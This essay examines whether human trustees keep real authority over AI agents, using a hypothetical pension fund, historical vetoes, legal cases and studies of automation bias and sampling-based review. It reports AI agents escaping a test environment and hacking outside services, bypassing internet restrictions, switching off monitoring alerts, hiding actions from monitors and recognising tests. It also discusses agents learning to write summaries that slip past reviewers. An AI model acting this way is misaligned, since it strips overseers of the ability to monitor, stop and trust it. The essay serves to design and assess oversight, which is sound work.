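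In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium told his prime minister that his conscience wouldn't let him sign a law permitting abortion. The constitution allowed the ministers to take over if the king was unable to reign, so they declared him unable to reign and signed the law themselves. Parliament restored his powers on 5 April, less than two days later. Baudouin's veto was finkish, because his refusal led the ministers to suspend his power to refuse. But he didn't want to block the law and had asked the government to find a way round his signature, so the case doesn't establish what would have happened if he had tried to block it.

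Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg said in December 2008 that he would not approve a law on euthanasia. The constitution then required him both to approve laws and to promulgate them, which means publishing them formally. Parliament amended it so that he only promulgates them, and he accepted the change. Unlike Baudouin, who got his formal power back, Henri permanently lost the power to approve laws.

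An inspector at the fund should therefore look for rules that a refusal would trigger, and find out who could change the veto after a refusal. A developer, though unelected, is in much the same position as Luxembourg's parliament if it can alter the approval settings in a routine update.

### Control at another's pleasure

A veto may work every time only because someone else lets it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that control of this kind isn't really control. In *Republicanism* (1997), he holds that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he requires that the people's control over their government should not depend on anyone's willingness to go along with it. Applied to the trustees, the argument is:

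1. People control an outcome only if it would follow their choice whichever way they chose.
2. The agents comply with the trustees' refusals, but nothing would stop the agents if they ceased to comply.
3. Whether a refusal takes effect therefore depends on the agents.
4. Whoever settles whether another's choice takes effect has the final control over the outcome.
5. The trustees therefore lack final control, however obliging the agents are.

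The first premise is a form of counterfactual dependence, and the second could be true of many real systems. The argument also explains a familiar kind of self-censorship. Trustees who suspected that the agents would ignore a very unwelcome refusal might stop making such refusals, and would then never learn whether they were right.

The claim about final control is harder to accept, because it seems to imply that nobody who acts through other people controls anything. David Hume observed in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, so that "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". Even a Roman emperor needed his guards to believe that they should obey him. Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, built a theory of management on the same fact in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He thought an order has authority only if its recipient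 accepts it, which people do when they understand the order, believe it fits the organisation's purpose and their own interests, and are able to carry it out. But a general controls an army even though the soldiers could all go home, so someone can depend on other people's obedience and still have control.

The general's control is still more secure than the slave's. A master can easily change his mind on his own, whereas a soldier who disobeys has to face all the others who are still obeying. Barnard noticed that people who benefit from an organisation want its orders to have authority, and put pressure on colleagues who defy them. Pettit's argument is therefore strongest against control that a single party could end alone, and much weaker when many people would have to stop obeying together.

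AI agents may be more like the master than the army, since the fund's agents all run on the same model. Suppose each of 20 human clerks has a 5% chance of defying an order, independently of the others. The chance that more than half of them defy it is less than one in a billion. If 20 copies of one model have the same 5% chance but always respond alike, the chance that more than half defy it is 5%.

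Barnard's reasons for obeying also don't apply easily to AI agents. An agent has no salary to lose, and it complies because of its training and technical limits on what it can do. This removes some human motives for disobedience, such as greed and grudges, but can make disobedience harder to predict. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation of why its agents had weakened and switched off monitoring alerts. The developer could retrain the model to change how the agents treat refusals, so the trustees' control may also last only as long as the developer allows.

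The trustees can strengthen their veto by having people other than the agents enforce it. Suppose the bank, the firm that holds the fund's shares and an outside administrator must each see the trustees' approval before a trade goes through. A refusal still relies on obedience, as Hume would expect, but the agents can't withdraw that obedience, and a refused trade would go through only if all three institutions failed at once.

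### Drills

The trustees could also test the veto by occasionally refusing something without warning. If they do this 30 times in a year and every refusal takes effect, they can be 95% confident that refusals fail no more than about 9.5% of the time. At that failure rate, 30 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05).

That is only partly reassuring, since a veto that fails one time in eleven would be a poor safeguard for a pension fund. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 successes in a row, or ten years of drills at the same rate. The calculation also assumes that each refusal has the same independent chance of failing.

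The result covers only cases like those in the drills. If 28 of the 30 refusals concern printing contracts and two concern investment policy, the limit for investment policy alone is about 78%. The trustees will be tempted to drill on printing contracts, because refusing a good investment policy may lose money. As a compromise, they could randomly choose some important policies that could be delayed a week with little harm, refuse them, and check the bank's records to see whether anything happened in the meantime. The agents must not know which refusals are drills, but some AI systems can recognise a test.

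Drills are good at catching a finkish veto that any refusal would disable, but they may miss one that fails only in a serious conflict. Baudouin, for example, could presumably have sent back a dozen minor decrees for correction without anyone declaring him unable to reign.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Emergencies test the power to stop in conditions that a drill can't easily reproduce, and OpenAI had several in 2026. In July its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company afterwards paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued,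 according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The company also expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts was false. On 20 September an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

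The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that this caused confusion about whether anyone should have stopped the run. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. If the August rule covered this alert, that was five times the rule's limit.

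OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company had fixed flaws and improved its shutdown systems. In late September OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

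These stops are much better evidence than a record of approvals. People at OpenAI halted expensive work while competing hard with Anthropic, and the broader pauses held until the company chose to end them. But nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents tried to prevent the pauses, so they are little evidence of whether people could stop agents that resist. OpenAI also chose what to stop and could keep selling its existing models, which made stopping bearable. The company was slow to stop a run when it needed to do so quickly.

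The company has since replayed the July incident through its new monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay tested only the alert, on an incident the company already knew about, and not whether anyone would stop the agents.

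OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The system could prevent a repeat of September's automatic failure, but it wouldn't help staff who were unsure whether to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system and no figures on how often anyone has used it.

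METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, examined some of OpenAI's controls and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

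OpenAI also decides for itself when to stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal advisory group may review the company's safety decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. The pauses are evidence that the company can stop its own training, but the public had no veto and benefited only because OpenAI chose to pause.

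## Whether authority requires understanding the decision

A veto that always takes effect is of little use to trustees who can't tell which proposals to refuse. It therefore seems that the pension fund's trustees must understand what they approve, but "understand" could mean several things.

Suppose the agents propose selling a tenth of the fund's government bonds to buy a stake in a toll road. A trustee could understand the agents' reasons, such as a forecast that traffic will grow. She could understand the likely consequences, perhaps that the fund would earn more in most years but couldn't sell the stake quickly if many members retired at once. She could know the alternatives, such as keeping the bonds or buying shares that are easy to sell. Or she could know how reliable the process behind the proposal is, for example from how often the agents' past forecasts came true.

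Someone can have any one of these without the others. One trustee might follow every step of the traffic forecast without learning that the fund could have bought something else. Another might know nothing about roads but know that the agents have forecast more accurately than three outside firms for ten years. The list in Article 14 of the AI Act does not include knowing the alternatives.

### Choosing under a description

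The argument that authority requires understanding runs as follows:

1. To decide is to choose between options under some description, such as "sell the bonds" and "keep the bonds".
2. Someone who can't tell the options apart doesn't choose between them.
3. Someone who approves a proposal without understanding it can't tell it apart from the alternatives.
4. Approving a proposal without understanding it is therefore not deciding.
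5. Real authority requires deciding, so it requires understanding.

The first premise draws partly on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action can be intentional under one description but not under another. Oedipus intentionally married Jocasta, but he did not intentionally marry his mother, because he did not know that Jocasta was his mother.

The second premise also looks right. Suppose a trustee picks one of two sealed envelopes, one containing an order to sell the bonds and the other an order to keep them. Her pick determines what happens to the bonds, but she hasn't chosen to sell or keep them, because she doesn't know which order she picked.

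The third premise is the weak one, because people can often tell options apart in the ways they care about while understanding little else. A patient considering a hip replacement may know that it should relieve her pain, that it carries a small risk of infection, and that she could try physiotherapy instead. Even if she has no idea how the surgeon will fix the new joint in place, she still decides whether to have the operation and leaves the method to the surgeon. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), the UK Supreme Court required doctors to take reasonable care that patients know the material risks and any reasonable alternatives, but not to teach them surgical technique.

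Similarly, a customer may read the price of a phone plan but not the clause that sends disputes to private arbitration, and courts will often hold her to the clause anyway. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn suggested in 1960 that such customers agree specifically to the few terms they bargained over and give "blanket assent" to the rest, provided the rest isn't unreasonable. Blanket assent may make the arbitration clause binding, but the phone company still chose the clause. The trustees probably give blanket assent to most of their 2,000 weekly proposals too.

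A minister may sign an order limiting a chemical in drinking water to 10 micrograms per litre without being able to judge the toxicology. Suppose a clerk had mistakenly put an order for 100 micrograms in her folder. If she would have signed that just as readily, the limit didn't depend on her at all. If she would have noticed, because the old limit was 50 and she had asked for a stricter one, then she chose to tighten the limit and her officials chose the exact figure.

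The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than its conclusion. People decide only on the differences they can see between their options. A trustee who approves the toll road knowing only that the agents recommend it has decided to follow their recommendation, but has made no decision about the road itself.

### The sale of Trans Union

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* is the best-known legal case about directors who approved something they barely understood. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, liable for agreeing to sell it. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* reprints the majority opinion.

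Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive, suggested a price of $55 a share to a buyer, Jay Pritzker. He based the price on what a buyer could borrow and repay, largely from the company's earnings, without estimating what the company was worth. He called a board meeting for the next day, a Saturday, without telling most of the directors what it was about. He spoke for 20 minutes and didn't mention that the price was his idea. After about two hours, the board approved the sale. Nobody on the board, including Van Gorkom, had read the agreement. He signed it that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera.

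Four of the five outside directors ran companies, and the fifth had been dean of a business school. The board knew Trans Union's business well, and knew that $55 was $17 more than its shares were selling for. But the directors didn't know where the price had come from, and they had no valuation to show what the company was worth. Two and a half weeks later they approved changes to the agreement "sight unseen". The text Pritzker then drew up differed considerably from what Van Gorkom had described to them, and it made a better offer harder to accept.

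The judges in the case held that the directors had made a decision, but with gross negligence. They ordered compensation for the shareholders and left the sale in place. The approval was a valid use of formal authority, even though the directors had used it badly, so the case doesn't support the argument that approving something without understanding it isn't deciding.

Delaware law protects directors who rely on reports from the company's officers, and the judges did not expect directors to work everything out for themselves. The court said such a report must at least be relevant to the decision and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". It thought a few reasonable questions would have revealed how little Van Gorkom and his finance chief could say about the company's value. The ruling is therefore closer to a rule about when directors may rely on others than to a requirement that they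 fully understand the decision.

The case is also a poor guide to what courts would do now. Delaware's legislature soon allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness, and such exemptions are now standard. Open Casebook says a Delaware court would probably not hold directors liable on the same facts today, even without an exemption.

### Trusting those who know better

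The opposing view is that people don't need to understand a decision if they have good grounds to trust whoever does. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) is the classic defence of such trust. It opens with beliefs Hardwig holds without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for some of these beliefs, but, as *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007) explains, one person's time and intellect are too limited to do it for all of them. Experts also have to rely on others. Hardwig describes a physics paper whose 99 authors relied on each other's work because no one could have done the whole experiment alone.

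Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how far this reasoning extends to AI systems that are more reliable than people. One answer, which Lange calls "AI Preemptionism", is that a user should replace her own reasons with the system's verdict. The case for it is arithmetical. Suppose the agents get 95% of benefit rulings right, a trustee gets 80% right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 230 of 1,000 rulings, and the agents will be right in 190 of those cases and the trustee in 40. If she always defers, 95% of all the rulings will be right, compared with 87.5% if she overrules the agents in a random half of the disagreements.

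Lange rejects this view because users may wrongly assume that a successful system has already accounted for everything they know. AI systems also tend not to show the signs of hesitation or doubt that would help a user notice when something is wrong. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict also has no reasons for her decision.

He proposes that users treat the system's output as one weighty reason among others. In practice, they should defer unless one of four conditions holds: the question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable, the system shows signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider. The last condition could help the trustee. Suppose that in 20 of the 230 disagreements she knows of a medical letter the agents never received, and she is right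 in 15 of them. By overruling the agents only in those 20 cases, she raises the share of correct rulings from 95% to 96%.

In every other case the trustee would do exactly what a preemptionist does, so the two views differ less than they first appear to. But she needs some understanding to recognize the exceptions. She can't notice missing evidence unless she knows what the agents looked at, or tell that a question is outside their proven area unless she knows what that area is. Lange accepts that few current systems easily meet the standard for this kind of trust.

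Deference to the agents also requires a track record. Appeals and new medical examinations will show within months whether the agents' benefit rulings were right, but it may take 20 years to learn whether the toll road was a good investment. For some questions, there can't be a track record. Whether to favour members close to retirement over younger ones depends on what the fund is for, and accurate forecasts can't show that the agents are good at answering that. If trustees defer to the agents on that question, they have let the agents decide it, however reliable the agents are.

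Even well-founded trust in the agents only gives the trustees good decisions, which they could also get without having any authority. They keep their authority over benefit rulings if they chose to rely on the agents, could notice when the agents no longer deserved that trust, and could then do something else. If they would keep deferring whatever happened, they have no real authority and are only lucky that the agents decide well.

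### Rule by systems nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher gives a political reason for requiring understanding. He uses "algocracy" for systems of governance in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He worries more that nobody can follow how these systems reach their results than that they collect data in secret, which was most critics' concern. He argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can participate in it and comprehend it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both.

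He illustrates the loss with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space on a shelf. Very different products end up side by side, and workers can't find anything unless the algorithm plots their route. They know the system is meant to use space efficiently, but no human could keep track of it.

Danaher doesn't think knowing a system's purpose is enough when the system has coercive power over people. If a tax algorithm selects someone for investigation, she should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, although she needn't know every detail. He is pessimistic about achieving this. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that programmers may be unable to interpret, and each new algorithm interacts with many others. Even an "interpretable" system may be interpretable only to specialists. He also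 admits that giving up such systems would have drawbacks, since they can catch tax evaders whom overworked officials would miss and may be less biased than those officials.

This is a good argument about what the fund owes a bus driver whose claim it refuses. It is less relevant to whether the trustees are in charge, because Danaher wants everyone affected by a decision to understand it. Trustees could understand and fully control every benefit ruling while keeping the drivers from understanding any of them. In the warehouse, the workers have lost control of their routes, but a manager who couldn't find a single book may still control the system well enough if she can see which orders arrive late and switch to another method.

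His standard does help determine how much the trustees need to know about a ruling. They should know which factors mattered and be able to question those factors. This requires more than knowing that the agents aim to rule accurately, but much less than knowing how the model works.

### What explanations do

An obvious remedy is to have the agents explain their proposals. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people judge an AI system's advice. They recruited 1,626 people online to decide whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Earlier studies had used AI systems much more accurate than the participants, so participants would have done best by copying the AI's answers. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate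 as people, and for the reviews they paid a bonus that nobody could earn by copying the AI.

Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighting the words that supported the answer. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, not a significant difference.

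That average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more likely to agree with it either way. Better explanations didn't prevent this on the logic questions, where a person wrote them and included plausible arguments for wrong answers. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer helped people catch its mistakes, possibly because most of those mistakes were easy to see.

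The participants also learned after each question whether they had been right. Trustees deciding on a toll road get no such feedback, so they might well do worse. But the models were simple by today's standards, and judging a beer review took about 17 seconds, so the effects may not be the same size at a pension fund.

Later work suggests that explanations help when they make advice easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that people solving mazes with an AI's help relied on it too much when checking was hard, and less so when the explanation made checking easier. Trustees can verify that the fund may sell its stake early if the agent attaches the page of the contract that allows it, but not if the agent just describes the stake as "flexible".

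People are also bad at knowing whether they have understood an explanation. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how these worked. Their ratings fell after they tried. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the "illusion of explanatory depth". Ratings fell much less for topics such as film plots, so it wasn't just general overconfidence. A trustee's sincere statement that she understands the toll-road proposal is therefore weak evidence until she has tried to explain it.

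### Testing for comprehension

An inspector could give a trustee 40 benefit claims and ask which ones the agents would refuse. Half should be refusals, because if the agents normally grant 80% of claims, someone who always guessed "grant" would score 80% on an ordinary sample. But predicting a decision is different from knowing whether it is right. A trustee might learn that the agents always refuse drivers under 50 without noticing that the rule is unlawful. Bansal and colleagues warn that guessing a model's predictions can be a misleading test of how well people decide with its help. The test can also be too strict, since a club chess player can't predict a grandmaster's next move but can confidently predict who will win.

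It is better for the inspector to ask the trustee what would have changed the decision. The trustee might answer that the agents would have granted a driver's claim if he had worked two more years. The inspector can then add two years to his work record, run the case through a copy of the agents and see whether the trustee was right. This comes close to what Danaher asks for, because it tests whether the trustee knows which factors mattered.

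Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect several other methods. Reviewers can record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, to avoid being anchored by it. At important moments, the software can show them questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" An organisation can also plant known errors, called canaries, in the agents' output and see whether reviewers catch them. This is a position paper and doesn't test the methods together. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

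Planting errors in proposals is the most direct test of whether trustees can tell options apart. The natural measure is the share of sound proposals they approve minus the share of flawed ones they approve. If they approve 99.5% of sound proposals and 44 of 50 flawed ones (88%), the difference is 11.5 percentage points, give or take about 9. A board that approved everything or refused proposals at random would score zero. A low score could also mean that the trustees had no time to look, which calls for a remedy other than training.

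The planted errors have to matter, because trustees who catch misspelt names and wrong dates may still miss that a proposal described as a one-year commitment of the fund actually commits it for ten. Someone other than the agents must plant the errors and withdraw the flawed proposals before anyone carries them out.

None of these tests covers reliability, but an inspector can ask the trustees how often they think the agents' benefit rulings are wrong, then compare their answers with an independent check of a few hundred rulings. Trustees who guess 1% when the true figure is 9% have no good basis for deferring to the agents, even if they could fully explain any single ruling.

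### Fluent summaries

Suppose the agents summarise the toll-road proposal in one sentence: "This moves a modest part of the bond holding into infrastructure to improve long-term returns." The sentence is clear and true, but it would be equally true whether the fund could sell the stake within a month or had to keep it for 12 years. A trustee who has read only the summary can't tell these investments apart, so she hasn't chosen between them. She can still repeat the sentence to a member or a regulator and sound as though she had.

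Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Expertise may not prevent this kind of mistake. In another study they cite, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could get worse if developers train agents on what reviewers approve. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it.

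Inspectors should take their questions from the contract or the agents' raw logs and ask trustees about something the summary leaves out, such as when the fund could get its money back. Asking trustees to explain a proposal in their own words won't expose the problem, since they can paraphrase the summary. Inspectors should also vary the questions. If the agents learn that trustees must name the assumption behind every approval, they can name one in each summary, and the trustees will only have to copy it.

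## How much humans can review, and whether sampling is enough

The pension fund's five trustees have 50 hours a week between them to review 2,000 decisions. If only one trustee looks at each decision, that allows an average of 90 seconds per decision. If all five had to read every proposal before voting, each would have 10 hours to read all 2,000, or 18 seconds per proposal.

Ninety seconds is enough to notice that a printing contract has the wrong year on it, but not to read the medical reports about a bus driver's back. In the same 50 hours, the trustees could instead pick 40 decisions at random and spend 75 minutes on each. They would then know a lot about those 40, but the other 1,960 would go unreviewed.

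### What a sample of 40 finds

Suppose 20 of the week's 2,000 decisions, or 1%, are bad. Each decision the trustees draw has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 40 are sound is about 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. The sample therefore contains at least one bad decision about 33% of the time. If the week includes a single disastrous decision, the trustees have a 40 in 2,000, or 2%, chance of drawing it.

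Sampling will probably catch a recurring fault before long. If the agents misread the same medical form every week and spoil 20 rulings each time, the chance that the trustees have drawn at least one spoiled ruling is 80% after four weeks and 96% after eight. But they will miss a one-off disaster 49 times out of 50, and sampling in later weeks doesn't improve those odds.

As with the veto drills, a clean record isn't very reassuring. After 40 clean reviews, the trustees can only be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of the decisions were bad. Lowering that limit to 1% would take seven and a half weeks of clean reviews, and the agents would have to behave the same way throughout.

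Skimming everything may also catch more errors than studying a few decisions closely. The sample contains an average of 0.4 bad decisions a week, while trustees who skimmed all 2,000 decisions would catch two even if they noticed only a tenth of the bad ones. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how people check AI systems' work with a formula from search theory. The chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. If κ is 5 minutes, a 90-second look finds the error 26% of the time.

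That formula assumes a reader could spot the error from the first second. For a toll road, a trustee might have to read for 20 minutes before they could spot an error. The table shows how many of the 20 bad decisions the trustees would catch in a week under each assumption.

| Decisions reviewed | Time on each | Caught if errors can show at once | Caught if 20 minutes' reading comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
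| 2,000 | 90 seconds | 5.2 | 0 |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 75 minutes | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The trustees should therefore skim the decisions whose errors are easy to see and study a sample of the rest. Seventy-five minutes is more than they need just to catch errors, but the extra time lets them find out why the agents made a mistake, which they need to know to prevent the next one.

### What people do with ninety seconds

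The case for skimming depends on the trustees staying alert, and people who work with a reliable machine often don't. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight, and gave some participants an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, people who had it missed the problem more often than people without it. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. This is called automation bias, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires overseers to be aware of it.

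Something similar may happen with newer systems. Lijo describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Consultants who used the AI finished faster than those without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo points out that people who trusted the AI too much and people who didn't care enough to check would produce the same results. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which relies on expert judgment from 14 interviews rather than measurement, concludes that operators review agents less critically as the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

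The most direct numbers on approving an agent's actions come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default before running a command that might do damage, and users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. However, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests, which suggests that many users had tired of them.

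The company then tested users' attention. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier that judges whether to block a command stopped 89% of the same commands.

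Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome this result. It sells Claude Code, it was announcing that the classifier would replace most of the requests, and it advertises that business customers who use the classifier complete about 25% more code changes. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they weren't working on their own projects. If people who click quickly get through more requests, they would make up a larger share of the later reviews, and some of the fall from 17% to 5% may reflect that as well as fatigue. Still, a board that caught 5% of bad decisions would be close to approving everything.

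Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of single commands. People may reject a plan just to improve it, so this difference may overstate how much more carefully they read plans. But it is some evidence that the trustees would do better with a few substantial questions than with 2,000 small ones.

Review can also thin out across a whole organisation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The study covered 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of proposals rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer had about twice as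 many proposals to review.

| Share of proposed changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review containing a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

As the company had more code to review, approvals without comment roughly doubled, while the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. Some of the people who approved without comment may have read carefully and found nothing to say.

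The share of changes that undid earlier ones didn't rise, which counts against a collapse in quality. He and colleagues warn that this measure can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The measure also doesn't show who was in charge, since code can stay good while people decide less and less about it.

### Patrols and fire alarms

Legislatures have a version of the fund's problem, because they can't review everything that government departments do. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two forms of oversight by the US Congress. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do, looking for violations of its goals. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, object to them and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that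 relying on alarms needn't mean that Congress has given up control, though it can look like neglect.

The fund's review of 40 random decisions is a patrol. Its alarms would be appeals and complaints from members, who know their own cases and together have far more than 50 hours a week to examine them. But complaints often come after the harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives the example of the long waits for treatment at veterans' hospitals that came to light in 2014. Congress investigated and passed a law, but veterans had already died while waiting.

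Some errors prompt no complaints. Members who receive too much money may not mention it, and hardly any members would notice if the fund had taken on too much risk. Whoever receives the complaints may also ignore some of them. Bellodi's *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* analysed 13 million public comments on proposed regulations and found that members of Congress respond selectively.

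Complaints can also help trustees choose which decisions to review. Suppose all 20 of the week's bad decisions are among 100 rulings on ill-health retirement. A random draw of 40 from the full 2,000 decisions has a 33% chance of including at least one bad decision. If a few complaints lead the trustees to draw 20 of the 40 from those rulings, the chance rises to 99%. But if the complaints are misleading and all the bad decisions are elsewhere, the chance falls to about 19%.

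### When a sample gives the trustees control

A sample gives the trustees authority over decisions they never read only if someone other than the agents draws it at random after the agents have committed to their decisions. If the agents could choose or predict the sample, they could take care over the 40 decisions in it and do as they liked with the rest.

The trustees' findings must also change what the agents do next. Suppose the agents misread a medical form in 10% of ill-health rulings, and the trustees find the error and order a correction. The trustees should then check a random sample of 40 later rulings of the same kind. If the agents were still making the error at the same rate, the chance of finding all 40 sound would be only 1.5%. Trustees who could only report the error would have something like the Queen's right to warn, as Bagehot described it. Patrols are also meant to discourage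 violations, but an agent may not fear being caught, so the trustees can't count on deterrence.

The trustees can leave a decision unread only if any harm from it would be reversible or small. The fund can pay arrears to a driver whose pension it wrongly refused, but it may be unable to get out of a bad 12-year investment. The trustees should therefore read every decision that could do large, irreversible harm, and sample only from the rest. Suppose the week's ten investment policy proposals take 90 minutes each, or 15 hours in total. That leaves 35 hours, enough for 28 random decisions at 75 minutes each, and the chance of finding a bad one among the remaining decisions falls from 33% to about 25%. This seems a good trade, since a random sample of 40 would have missed any particular investment policy 98% of the time.

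Many organisations will feel pressure to review less than this. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by a technology officer at the software company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable cost of running one bank's customer-service agent. It argues that human review should depend on what is at stake and whether the action is reversible. That is sensible as long as the agents don't decide what counts as high-stakes, and the limits apply to totals as well as single transactions. Without a limit on totals, a hundred small purchases could commit the fund to something the trustees would have refused.

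Finally, bad decisions must not be concentrated where nobody looks. A random draw from all 2,000 decisions covers every kind. But if the trustees leave out decisions that the agents label "routine", or trades made overnight, sampling the rest will not reveal what goes wrong in the ones they left out.

### Governing a policy

One objection to sampling is that it lets the trustees govern the agents' policy but not individual decisions. Suppose the agents refuse a driver's claim for a back injury and no trustee ever sees it. The trustees may control how the agents treat back injuries in general, but they made no decision about this driver.

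The reply is that people in charge of large organisations have always worked this way. A minister who sets the rules for a benefit controls thousands of decisions without reading them, because changing the rules would change the decisions. Trustees who sample, correct and sample again could have the same kind of control over the driver's claim. If they had told the agents to give more weight to his doctor's letter, he might have received his pension.

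This is a good reply for recurring decisions, since the trustees can apply what they learn from one batch to the next. It doesn't work for the toll road, which the fund will buy only once. The reply also leaves out what the fund owes the driver. Under the 2018 data protection guidelines, he could reasonably say that his claim had no human oversight, even if the policy behind it had plenty.

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a similar disagreement about legislatures. Some scholars assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so delegating amounts to abdicating. Others assume that oversight will prevent this. The trustees don't have to assume either, because they can check whether the agents' rulings change after a correction.

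### Letting AI systems do the reviewing

An AI reviewer could read all 2,000 decisions and refer the doubtful ones to the trustees. Suppose it flagged 89% of bad decisions, the rate at which Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands, and 0.4% of sound ones. The second figure comes from Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports a test of the classifier on 10,000 real actions. The trustees would receive about 18 of the 20 bad decisions and 8 sound ones, and could spend nearly two hours on each. They would see far more of the bad decisions than if they reviewed a random sample at the same pace.

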